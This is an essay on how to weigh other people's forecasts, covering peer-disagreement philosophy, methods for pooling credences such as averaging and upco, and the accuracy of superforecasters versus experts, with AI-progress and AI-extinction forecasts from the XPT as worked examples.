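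Independence still lets people discount those who disagree with them on related questions, though. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her view on abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion. Elga uses this to explain why equal weight doesn't force everyone to suspend judgement on everything controversial. But a person who fears AI could likewise discount every forecaster who doesn't, on the ground that they are also wrong about how soon AI will match humans and how hard it will be to control. The best protection is to judge forecasters on related questions that already have answers, which are easier to find in AI than in ethics.

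### Whether equal weight condemns itself

Many philosophers reject the equal-weight view. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the wider family of views that call for moving towards one's peers has had a largely negative reception. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes in equal weight has to become less confident in it, because so many able colleagues disagree. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspected he was a bit more confident in his position than the position allows.

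Elga later replied that the view should not apply to itself. Christensen (2026) notes in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that this exemption looks arbitrary. If philosophers are too unreliable for anyone to be sure about other hard questions, the same should hold for the question of whether the view is correct.

Christensen answers that a person can doubt the theory and still reasonably do as it recommends. Suppose people short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get a certain kind of sum right only one time in six. Someone who learns that they are short of oxygen should give their answer to such a sum about a one in six chance of being right. They don't need a theory of rational belief to see this, and coming to doubt such a theory would be no reason to become more confident in their answer.

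A simpler defence is that people who take account of their own fallibility can expect to be more accurate. Christensen thinks this doesn't work for everyone, because philosophers also disagree about how to measure the accuracy of a credence. If the measure is distance from the truth, someone with a credence of 60% would expect to do best by claiming 100%. Forecasters who accept the Brier score don't have this problem. They can use equal weight as a working method and check whether it improves their scores, without settling whether it is correct as a philosophical theory.

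### An onlooker facing two better judges

On Elga's rule, an onlooker who is less skilled than both superforecasters and experts should give their own forecast little weight. But the rule doesn't settle which group to follow when their figures differ, as on the Olympiad question. Someone who takes the midpoint is assuming that the two groups are equally reliable on that question, which is the onlooker's own judgement. Asking a third group whom to trust would also depend on the onlooker's judgement, because they would have to choose that group.

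Elga separates the question of how far to trust an adviser from what to do once that is settled. He doesn't answer the first question because it is so large and varies so much by subject. Kelly allows that someone with nothing to go on except the opinions of equals should weigh those opinions equally, but this too applies only after that person has decided that the groups are equals.

Christensen considers a third person who meets the two people at 20% and 80% and can also see their evidence. If the third person is about as good a judge as the other two, he or she should work out what the evidence supports and treat the two opinions as further evidence. The opposing opinions partly cancel, so the third person ends up below 50%. Christensen makes an exception for a third person whose judgment is so much worse than the others' that he or she shouldn't try to assess the evidence at all.

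Most people who follow AI are probably somewhere in between. They can't tell whether a new training method will keep working with ten times the computing power, but they can often tell whether a forecaster has answered the main opposing argument, or seems not to know about a result from last month. When better judges disagree, even a weak judgement about the right part of the question can be enough to decide between them.

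### Epistemic modesty as a general policy

In a 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of epistemic modesty. Lewis argued that on almost any question, the views of your equals and betters should determine your credence, and your own conviction should count no more than any other equal's.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%. Adam knows it too, and the right answer can't depend on which person he is, so he should also say 60%. Kelly would want Adam to look at the leaves again and give what he sees some weight. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already includes his reading of the leaves, so adding it again would count it twice.

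Averaging also reduces error. If people's errors are independent and not all biased in the same direction, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. Lewis would give real experts, when they exist, far more weight than an amateur. He reasonably asks people who reject experts because of their poor record how they are better. A superforecaster's bad miss on AI doesn't show that the person pointing it out would have done better. Someone who thinks they have an argument that the experts have missed should predict what the experts would say after hearing it, and preferably ask them.

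If everyone followed this advice and reported only the result, however, the averages would get worse. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% and announces the new figure, while Adam, who hasn't heard from her, still says 80%. Charlie, another equal, looks at the tree, privately thinks 40%, and averages all three figures to get 60%. The average of their three independent estimates is 53%; Charlie's is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. In a larger group, people can end up deferring to a consensus that hardly anyone reached independently. And if nobody looks at trees because deferring is easier, the group stops learning about them.

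The more serious difficulty is that a modest person still has to choose whom to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. Most experts on explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. One had to know something about the answer to see that it was a question for physicists. For AI extinction, the candidates include machine-learning researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters, and Field's survey found that the first two hold very different views. Lewis suggests checking whether either group persuaded the other when they talked, but in the XPT neither did.

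### Keeping two numbers

Forecasters can avoid this double counting by keeping two credences. One is an independent impression, which is based on the evidence and arguments but not on the fact that other people hold certain beliefs. The other is an all-things-considered view, which also takes those beliefs into account. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea goes back to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Lewis later arrived at the same distinction in different words. Beatrice would report 40% as her impression, so that others can combine it with theirs, and use 60% when deciding what to do.

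*Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper about the first of these numbers, shows how much it can help a group. A team of five answers logic problems by majority vote. The best member, Violet, is right 90% of the time, and the others are each right 75% of the time, independently of each other. The team is right 90% of the time if everyone copies Violet, but about 93% of the time if each member votes for the answer they worked out alone. So a member who disagrees with Violet should vote for their own answer, even though they should believe that Violet is probably right.

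A person can form an independent impression even after seeing someone else's answer. Someone who saw Violet's answer before starting can still work through the problem and see where the reasoning leads. Similarly, someone who has read the tournament medians can still form their own impression, and should change it if a forecaster's argument convinces them. This is harder to do honestly with AI than with logic problems, because a person's sense of which arguments are plausible comes partly from the people they talk to. Their impression may therefore be much less independent than it feels.

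Keeping two numbers preserves information, but how far apart they should be still depends on how much weight the other people's forecasts deserve.

### Scott Alexander's update

In July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander considered how to respond to the XPT's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, the experts' was 3%, and his own estimate was 33%. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. Alexander didn't restate his own figure in those terms, so part of the gap may come from different definitions.

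Alexander felt pressure to defer. He wishes that people who think the moon landing was fake would trust the experts, so it seemed hypocritical not to do the same. But he had read an account by a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and was more worried about AI than most. It described colleagues who suspected that recent progress was hype, and one who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. Alexander found these arguments poor. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and said that going any lower would conflict too much with his intuition.

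His odds in favour moved modestly, from about 1:2 to between 1:3 and 1:4. If he had given his own figure and the two groups' medians equal weight, he would have reached 12%. To reach 20–25% by averaging his 33% with the midpoint of the two medians, he would have to give his own view roughly 60–75% of the weight.

On the equal-weight view, he could justify that only with reasons that didn't depend on his opinion about AI risk. Some of his reasons met this condition. The forecasts dated from before ChatGPT, and according to a leak, GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. But he thought that even after an adjustment for recent events, the tournament could support only 5% to 10%. He stayed above that mainly because the other side's arguments seemed bad to him, and Independence rules out reasons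 of that kind.

Kelly's view is more favorable to him if his 33% was a sound reading of the evidence. He could then fairly discount people who made bad arguments, and because the participants had worked in teams, their agreement counts for less than agreement among the same number of people judging independently. If the 33% was not a sound reading, he should have lowered it before he heard of the tournament. Either way, a few arguments relayed by a participant who shared his worries are weak evidence of how more than a hundred people reasoned.

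Strong modesty would have moved him almost all the way to the group's average. If all 89 superforecasters and 32 AI experts had answered, his 33% would have raised that average by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Deferring to the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 instead would have brought him to about 5%. To stay near 33%, he would have needed to defer to an unusually worried group, such as safety researchers.

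I think Alexander was right to lower his estimate but stopped too early. He could have kept 33% as his independent impression, and it was useful to publish it. For making decisions, he should have used a number below 20%, because the point at which a lower number felt wrong to him isn't evidence of how reliable the other forecasters are. The tournament's poor start on AI questions was a reason not to go all the way down to 3%, though a mistake about training costs is only weak evidence of a mistake about extinction.

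## How to calculate the size of the update

Averaging Alexander's 33% and the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38% as percentages, with equal weight, produced 12%. Averaging them as odds, by a method explained below, gives less than 4%. The weights are equal in both calculations, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the averaging method. Anyone who takes other people's forecasts into account must therefore choose a rule for combining them, and each common rule is right only under particular assumptions about the evidence behind the forecasts.

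### A forecast as a piece of evidence

When an expert gives an event a 30% chance, their giving that number is an observation, like the invitation to journalists in the earlier example. Its likelihood ratio is how often the expert would say 30% about an event that is going to happen, divided by how often they would say it about one that isn't. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) say that multiplying your odds by this ratio is the correct method in principle, but nobody has the necessary figures. With two yes-or-no questions and two advisers who round to the nearest 10%, you would need a view in advance on more than 300,000 combinations of answers and outcomes.

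There is a shortcut if the expert is calibrated and you know the prior. Take the question of whether a driverless taxi service will open in a certain city by the end of next year. Suppose that one in ten comparable cities gets such a service in that time, so the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the expert is calibrated, three in ten of the cities to which they give 30% will get the service. So hearing "30%" must be strong enough evidence to move the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7:

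likelihood ratio = expert's odds ÷ prior odds = 3/7 ÷ 1/9 ≈ 3.9

The expert's 30% is therefore evidence for the event, even though it is well below 50%. If the expert had said 10%, the ratio would have been 1 and you would have learned nothing.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how reliable the expert is. An expert who gives 30% to every city provides no evidence, whatever their credentials. Easwaran and colleagues also discuss a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the home team. You can correct for this bias by comparing the person's forecast with the one they would give with no special information. If the taxi expert gives 15% to cities they know nothing about, their 30% has a likelihood ratio of only 3/7 ÷ 3/17, or about 2.4. The selection effects described earlier are a reason to make this correction for people who went into AI because they expected a lot from it. A forecaster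 who habitually expects little change needs the opposite correction.

### Combining 20% and 30%

Suppose you have seen the taxi company's test cars in the city, which raised your credence that the service will open from 10% to 20%. The expert hasn't heard about the cars but knows that the regulator is happy with the company's safety record, and says 30%. Both numbers are independent impressions, so neither of you has moved towards the other. What should your credence be now?

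The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

combined credence = (your credence + their credence) ÷ 2

This gives 25%. It would be right if you and the expert had the same evidence, one of you had read it correctly, and you had no idea which. But the rule ignores the possibility that each of you knows something different. Easwaran and colleagues also show that if you average each new opinion with your current one, the result depends on the order in which you meet people. Suppose a group of forecasters gives the taxi service 5%. If you start at 20% and average with the expert first and the forecasters second, you end at 15%. The opposite order gives about 21%, and averaging all three at once gives 18%. You can avoid this problem by keeping a list of everyone you have consulted on the question, though few people do.

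Averaging log odds means taking the logarithm of each person's odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. For two people there is no need for logarithms, because the result is the same as

combined odds = √(your odds × their odds)

For three people, the combined odds are the cube root of the product of all three odds. In the taxi example, the rule gives √(1/4 × 3/7), which is odds of 0.33, or a probability of just under 25%. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that, if everyone started from the same prior, this is the credence of an imaginary person whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's.

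The two kinds of average nearly coincide here, but they diverge when someone's estimate is close to 0% or 100%. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person checks under the first bed and another checks under the second. Neither sees anything, and each divides almost all their credence equally between the two beds they haven't checked. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance that the monster is under the third bed. Averaging log odds gives 95%, because the near-zero estimates for the other two beds have more influence. This sensitivity to near-zero estimates is also why Alexander's three numbers gave such different results. Changing the superforecasters' figure from 0.38% to 0.0038% barely affects an average of percentages, but it changes the odds by a factor of a hundred.

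A third option is to adopt the better-informed person's number:

combined credence = their credence

Adopting the expert's figure, here 30%, is right if the expert has all your evidence, started from your prior and reasons as well as you would. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool what they know and agree on a figure. One then does more research while the other stays at home, and the one at home should accept whatever figure the other comes back with. But in the taxi example, the expert hasn't heard about the test cars, so their 30% doesn't take them into account.

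If the two pieces of evidence are separate and you share a prior, the rule is

combined odds = your odds × their odds ÷ prior odds

Your odds and the expert's odds both include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing the product by the prior odds corrects this. If your odds are 1/4 (20%), the expert's are 3/7 (30%) and the prior odds are 1/9 (10%), the combined odds are 1/4 × 3/7 ÷ 1/9 = 27/28, or a probability of about 49%.

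Counting cases gives the same answer, though it may seem high. Suppose there are 10,000 such cities, of which 1,000 will get the service and 9,000 won't. Test cars appear in 450 of the first group and 1,800 of the second, so 20% of cities with test cars will get the service. The regulator is happy in 540 of the first group and 1,260 of the second, so 30% of cities with a happy regulator will get it. The evidence is separate if, within each group, test cars are equally common whether or not the regulator is happy. In that case, both things are true of 243 cities that will get the service and 252 that won't, so the probability is 243 out of 495, or 49%.

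The last rule is upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It multiplies the odds without dividing by anything:

combined odds = your odds × their odds

In probabilities, with *p* for your credence and *q* for theirs, this is

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

According to Easwaran and colleagues, the formula goes back to an 1857 article by George Boole on how to weigh testimony. It assumes that the evidence is separate and that a forecast of 50% is neutral. More exactly, it gives the correct answer if the chance that the expert says *q* is proportional to *q* when the event will happen and to 1 − *q* when it won't. Such an expert says 90% nine times as often about events that will happen as about events that won't.

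For the taxi service, upco gives odds of 3 to 28, or about 10%, which is close to the prior only by coincidence. The result is lower than either forecast, although you and the expert both found evidence that the service would open. Plain upco measures each forecast against a prior of 50%, so it counts both 20% and 30% as evidence against the opening. With the correct prior of 10%, the same forecasts give 49%. Most questions about AI progress are about whether something unusual will happen by a certain date, so a 50% prior will usually be badly wrong. For cases like this, where people share background knowledge, Easwaran and colleagues offer the version that divides by the prior.

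The forecasters, who say 5%, have noticed that the city council delays every transport scheme, which neither you nor the expert knew. Their likelihood ratio is 1/19 ÷ 1/9, or about 0.47, so your odds fall from 27/28 to about 0.46, and your credence from 49% to 31%. You would also reach 31% if you heard from the forecasters first. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Jeffrey Pooling* that, given some neutral assumptions, upco is the only way of combining credences that makes the order irrelevant in general. The 31% is still above all three forecasts because the two pieces of evidence in favour outweigh the one against.

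### When the answer lies outside the range

The 49% is higher than anyone's own estimate, and many people's first reaction is that this can't be right. Easwaran and colleagues answer with a case from Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct, and a colleague who works it out independently is 96% confident. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, which is absurd because the colleague has just confirmed the dose. Upco raises it to more than 99.8%, because two competent doctors are very unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. It occurs whenever people have moved in the same direction from the prior for different reasons, and no average can produce it because an average never exceeds the highest estimate or falls below the lowest.

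One objection to upco is that it can change an estimate when nobody has learned anything. If two people each say that a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six, their odds are 1 to 5, so upco gives 1 to 25, or less than 4%. The answer should still be 1/6, because neither person has learned anything about the die.

Here the prior was 1/6 and neither person has any evidence beyond it, so dividing by the prior odds of 1 to 5 restores the correct figure. The problem also disappears if you apply upco to all six faces instead of to "six" and "not six", since an even prior over six faces is 1/6 each. Easwaran and colleagues give another example of the same problem. You have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either 8 or 9 April, with equal probability. If you apply upco to "8 April" and "not 8 April", Alice's 50% counts as neutral and you stay at 1 in 365. If you apply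 it to all the days of the year, you correctly end up at 50%. Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone are also spread over many years, so plain upco can give different answers depending on how you group the years.

A harder version of the objection concerns luck. Suppose an urn contains fair coins and biased coins that land heads two times out of three. Someone draws a coin, and two people with separate evidence about which kind it is each give heads a 60% chance. Upco combines these into 69%, which is too high, because even a biased coin has only a two-thirds chance of landing heads. Their evidence is about the type of coin, not the outcome of the toss, so the solution is to apply Upco to their credences that the coin is biased. Each must be 60% confident of that, which combines to 69% and implies a 62% chance of heads.

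The taxi example might need the same treatment. Suppose everyone agrees that the service can open only if the company has secretly chosen this city, and that even then there is a 50% chance it won't be ready in time. If your evidence and the expert's are both about the company's choice, each probability for the service has to be doubled to get the probability that the company chose the city. The prior goes from 10% to 20%, your estimate from 20% to 40%, and the expert's from 30% to 60%. The separate-evidence rule then gives odds of 2/3 × 3/2 ÷ 1/4 = 4, or an 80% chance that the company has chosen the city, so a 40% chance that the service will open. The direct calculation gave 49%, and with a few more optimistic experts it would have passed the 50% that everyone accepts as the maximum. With AI forecasts, it therefore helps to ask what the experts' evidence is about. A researcher may know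 a lot about whether a method works but nothing about whether a company will release a product on time.

People who have studied the same evidence can still learn from each other's agreement, but less than if their evidence differed. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who have the same data and both give rain a 55% chance. They know that the correct reading of the data is either 60% or 40%, and each is 75% sure that it is 60%. If their mistakes are independent, their agreement makes it 90% likely that 60% is the correct reading, and the chance of rain rises to 58%.

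### A layperson and two experts who disagree

Taking the midpoint between two experts conflicts with trusting either of them, as Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) explain in *Updating on the evidence of others*. Suppose you have no evidence of your own, and you would adopt each expert's number if you heard only that one but take the midpoint if you heard both. Earlier results by Dawid and colleagues, and by Zhang, show that these policies are compatible only if you are certain that the experts will never disagree.

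To see why, suppose that 30% is the highest number either expert gives. You hear the first expert say 30%, so you believe 30%. The second expert will say 30% or lower, so if you plan to split the difference, your estimate will either stay at 30% or fall. But if your estimate might fall and can't rise, it should already be below 30%. Your plan is consistent only if the second expert always says 30% when the first does. The same argument then applies to the next-highest number, and so on down the scale.

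The separate-evidence rule avoids the problem, because a second expert who also said 30% would take you above 30%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that it is the right way for a layperson to settle a disagreement when both experts started from the layperson's own prior and then gathered separate evidence, even if the layperson doesn't know what that evidence was. A resident who knows only the 10% base rate, and hears 30% from the taxi expert and 5% from the forecasters, would calculate odds of 3/7 × 1/19 ÷ 1/9, or a probability of about 17%. This is close to the midpoint only by coincidence. If both had said 30%, the answer would have been 62%.

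If the experts started from different, known priors, you can divide each expert's odds by that expert's own prior odds, and multiply your prior odds by the results. Suppose the taxi expert started at 20%, because services of this kind have been spreading fast, and moved to 30%. The forecasters started at 4%, because most transport projects are late, and moved to 5%. Both found evidence in favour, with likelihood ratios of 1.7 and 1.3, so the resident should go up from 10% to 19%. The gap between 30% and 5% came almost entirely from the choice of base rate, so the resident should ask which base rate suits the question better. This may be common in disagreements about AI, where forecasters often start from how rarely things change and experts from how fast their field has been moving.

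Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider the case where you don't know the experts' priors. Upco then combines those priors along with the evidence, which is reasonable only if you think the priors themselves contain some insight.

The XPT medians don't meet these conditions. Participants worked in teams and read much of the same material, and nobody recorded their priors. Applying the rule to the Olympiad question anyway combines 2.3% and 8.6% into 18% if the shared prior was 1%, or 2% if it was 10%. So a layperson who knew only the two medians could not have settled the disagreement by calculation.

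### How much of the evidence is shared

In most real cases, you and an expert share some evidence but not all of it. If you can identify what you share, you can adapt the separate-evidence rule by replacing the prior with the credence that the shared evidence supports. Suppose your 20% came mostly from a news report about the company's expansion, which the expert had also read. The report alone would have raised the prior from 10% to 18%, or odds of 2 to 9. The combined odds are then 1/4 × 3/7 ÷ 2/9, which gives 33% instead of 49%. If the expert knew everything you knew, the shared evidence would support your own 20%, and the formula would give the expert's 30%. Adopting the better-informed person's number is therefore a special case of this rule.

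In a large group, nobody can list what information each pair of people shares. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) starts with an example showing that the forecasts alone can't determine the combined probability. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. The combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 4/5 if they saw different tosses.

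Their general model treats whatever will decide an event as a pool of many small pieces of information, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces and gives the probability that those pieces support. If all the forecasters see the same pieces, the average is correct. If they see entirely different pieces, their evidence should be added up. For the cases in between, Satopää and colleagues assume that everyone sees the same amount and that every pair of forecasters has the same overlap. The average evidence then typically needs multiplying by about

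*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *λ*)

where *N* is the number of forecasters and *λ* is the share of one forecaster's information that another also has. (There is a further factor, which is close to 1 if the whole group has seen only a small part of the pool.) The result is roughly the number of independent sources that the group is worth.

Suppose a hundred experts all give the taxi service 30%. The model has an even prior and uses a scale slightly different from log odds, so applying it to a 10% prior is only an approximation, but the pattern is clear:

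| Share of evidence in common | Independent sources | Combined forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 43% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 62% |
| None | 100 | Almost 100% |

If the experts have half their evidence in common, ten of them count as 1.8 independent sources and a hundred count as 2.0. Even a million would count as only two, because each new expert mostly relies on papers the others have already read. Asking a different kind of person, with different sources, can easily add more information than asking ninety more experts.

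To apply this, give each forecaster a weight and use it as an exponent on their likelihood ratio:

combined odds = prior odds × (first likelihood ratio)^(first weight) × (second likelihood ratio)^(second weight) × …

A weight of 1 means counting someone's evidence as entirely new, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. A weight of one half means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. If a hundred experts are worth two sources, each expert gets a weight of 0.02. Neyman cites a study in which a total weight of 2, divided equally among the forecasters, worked well on real-world data. In the model above, a large group would have this total weight if its members shared about half their evidence. For a group of AI experts, a total between 1 and 1.5 seems safer, since most of them rely on the same published benchmarks and papers.

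If you trust an expert more than yourself, you should usually express this by giving your own evidence less weight, rather than by giving the expert a weight above 1. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, a weight above 1 oddly implies that the expert's evidence is stronger than the expert thinks it is. A weight of 2 treats it as twice as strong, which in the taxi example would take you from 20% to 79% after hearing an expert say 30%.

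Discussion creates another kind of overlap. Suppose two people each start at 60% on a question with an even prior, then compare notes, apply upco and both move to 69%. A third person at 80% who multiplies in both of their new odds will reach 95%, as if four people had each brought separate evidence for 60%. Giving each of the two a weight of one half gives the correct answer, 90%. The final forecasts of a tournament in which people worked in teams should be discounted in the same way. Forecasts the participants made before talking to each other are better inputs, if the organisers publish them.

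### When to extremize

Extremizing means moving a combined forecast further from the prior than the average is, because each source has some evidence the others lack. The weights then add up to more than 1. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, a small move in this direction is more likely to improve the average than to make it worse, unless everybody has the same information. They expect the right amount to be larger for bigger, more diverse and more knowledgeable groups, and smaller for hard problems and for people who work together or share sources. A hundred AI experts know the subject well, which favors extremizing more, but they also read the same papers, which favors extremizing less.

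The model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated. If the experts are overconfident, their forecasts are already too far from the prior, and the average may need to move back towards it, which corresponds to a total weight below 1. Even with calibrated forecasters, the best correction is sometimes towards the prior, because the result of Satopää and colleagues only shows which direction is more likely to help and doesn't guarantee that it will help on a particular question.

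It is also easy to extremize in the wrong direction. Satopää and colleagues use an even prior, so their method moves an average towards whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer. In the taxi example, that would lower the 25% average, even though both people had raised their forecasts from 10%. When the prior is low, extremizing often means raising an average of 25%.

### A check you can do by hand

Because the prior and the overlap are usually guesses, it helps to repeat the calculation with other plausible values. First, you divide the odds from each of the other forecasts by the prior odds to get a likelihood ratio, and multiply your own odds by all the ratios. Next, you repeat this with the square root of each ratio, which treats about half of the other people's evidence as new to you. Then you repeat both calculations with a lower and a higher prior.

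For the taxi service, with your 20%, the expert's 30% and the forecasters' 5%, the results are:

| Prior | Others' evidence entirely new | Others' evidence half new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 67% | 42% |
| 10% | 31% | 25% |
| 15% | 15% | 18% |

The prior makes much more difference here than the overlap. Raising the prior from 5% to 15% turns the forecasters' 5% from neutral into strong evidence against the service, and makes the expert's 30% weaker evidence for it. Spending an hour finding better comparison cities would therefore help more than spending it working out who had read what. Whether a better prior is needed at all depends on the decision. A taxi driver who would start looking for other work at a 10% chance doesn't need one, since every figure in the table is above 10%, but a driver who would do so only at 30% does.

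## What past accuracy says about whom to weigh more

The calculations for the taxi service took every forecast at face value. If one group has been more accurate on similar questions, its forecasts deserve more weight, and past scores can show roughly how much. Many people who follow forecasting believe, on thin evidence, that superforecasters beat experts, even intelligence analysts who can read secret reports. In the XPT, the experts did better than the superforecasters on questions about AI.

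### Whether forecasters beat experts in general

In November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in a US government tournament had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. The figure spread widely. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) looked for the evidence behind it and for other studies comparing forecasters with experts, but found surprisingly few such studies.

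People usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament, and colleagues. It covers 139 questions about world affairs from 2013 and 2014. The analysts' internal prediction market had an average error of 0.23 on a version of the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project tried many ways of combining its volunteers' forecasts, and the best one scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

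Part of that gap probably came from how the forecasts were combined. The winning method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, and nobody did the same for the analysts' forecasts. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts had, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), Leech and Yagudin estimate that the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison was 10%, which could be chance.

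The study also had no group made up only of superforecasters. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, concede in their reply that there are no data comparing superforecasters directly with analysts. They argue indirectly that superforecasters would plausibly have beaten the analysts' market. The winning method beat that market, and in the tournament's next year, superforecasters trading in their own market were about as accurate as the winning method. But the analysts' market apparently attracted little trading, so beating it wouldn't show that superforecasters are more accurate than the analysts.

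The analysts chose which questions to answer, and they may not have been experts on those questions, either. A commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been answering questions about the rouble.

A few studies have compared forecasters with domain experts. In the one that Leech and Yagudin rate best, health professionals and forecasters performed similarly. In another, the forecasting company Hypermind tracked both groups across 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues. On this evidence, a reasonable starting point is to weight the two groups about equally and to give extra weight to people who belong to both.

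Leech and Yagudin suspected, with only 40% confidence, that machine learning might be an exception. They argued that people need to understand how such models work to predict what larger ones will be able to do. The XPT began three months later.

### How the XPT forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. On these, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

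Individual participants did not beat two formulas that need no judgement, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such formulas. Even so, someone choosing between two groups of people should also extend the current trend and check which group's forecast is closer to it.

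On AI, the groups came apart. The institute reports how much probability each gave to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

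AI did better than either group expected on all four, and the experts were less surprised each time.

### Turning the scores into a weight

Suppose that either the experts or the superforecasters have the right probabilities for AI questions, and that you thought both equally likely before seeing any results. Each ratio in the table is then a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. If the four questions were independent, you could multiply the ratios:

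2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1, at which you would more or less ignore the superforecasters, are far too strong because the four questions weren't independent. All four were about how well AI could read, reason and do mathematics, and much the same improvements in language models produced all four results. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed all four for that one reason. If the results amount to one surprise, they should count once, at the typical ratio, which is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1.

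The overlap formula for groups of forecasters gives rough estimates for the cases in between. If the four questions had half their evidence in common, they would count as 1.6 independent questions, and the factor would be about 5. If they had 90% in common, the factor would be about 3. Because the questions were so similar, a factor near 3 is easier to defend than anything much higher.

Odds of 3 to 1 translate into weights of 75% and 25%. One XPT question that is still open asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so the weighted forecast is

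0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 1% = 7%

Equal weights would give 5%, and weights of 65 to 1 would give 8.9%. Averaging percentages suits this case because we are uncertain which group to believe. If the groups had separate evidence, the group with the poorer record would instead get a smaller exponent on its likelihood ratio.

The same arithmetic suggests that the experts also underestimated the pace of progress. A forecaster who had given each of the four results a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by a factor of 31 if the questions were independent, or 2.4 if they were one surprise. That is nearly as large as the experts' lead over the superforecasters. Such a forecaster is easy to invent after the results are known, so it should get a lower prior than the two real groups. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat the experts' figure as a ceiling.

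Results from outside AI make the experts' lead look less impressive. On two climate technologies, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

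So the experts' edge on AI may come partly from a general lean towards fast progress, which happened to be right about language models and wrong about hydrogen. Such a lean wouldn't be surprising, given how people become experts. If the edge comes only from this lean, it will last only as long as AI keeps exceeding expectations. If the experts instead know more about AI, they would also foresee a slowdown before the superforecasters did. The four AI questions can't separate these explanations, because AI exceeded expectations on every one, so it is safer to round the factor of 3 down than up.

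### Forecasts of fast progress take longer to fail

Another reason for caution is that anyone who scores forecasts before they have all come due will see the failures of slow forecasts first. A forecast that AI won't reach some milestone for decades is proven wrong the day AI reaches it, while a forecast that AI will reach it soon can't be proven wrong until its date has passed.

Imagine ten independent milestones that AI might reach within four years. A fast group gives each one a 50% chance and a slow group gives each one 20%. Suppose that the slow group is right and AI reaches two of the ten, one of them in the first two years. At the halfway point, only one question has an answer, and the fast group gave it 2.5 times as much probability. It looks like the better group. By the end, the eight failures count too:

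(0.5 ÷ 0.2)² × (0.5 ÷ 0.8)⁸ ≈ 0.15

That is a factor of about 7 in favour of the slow group.

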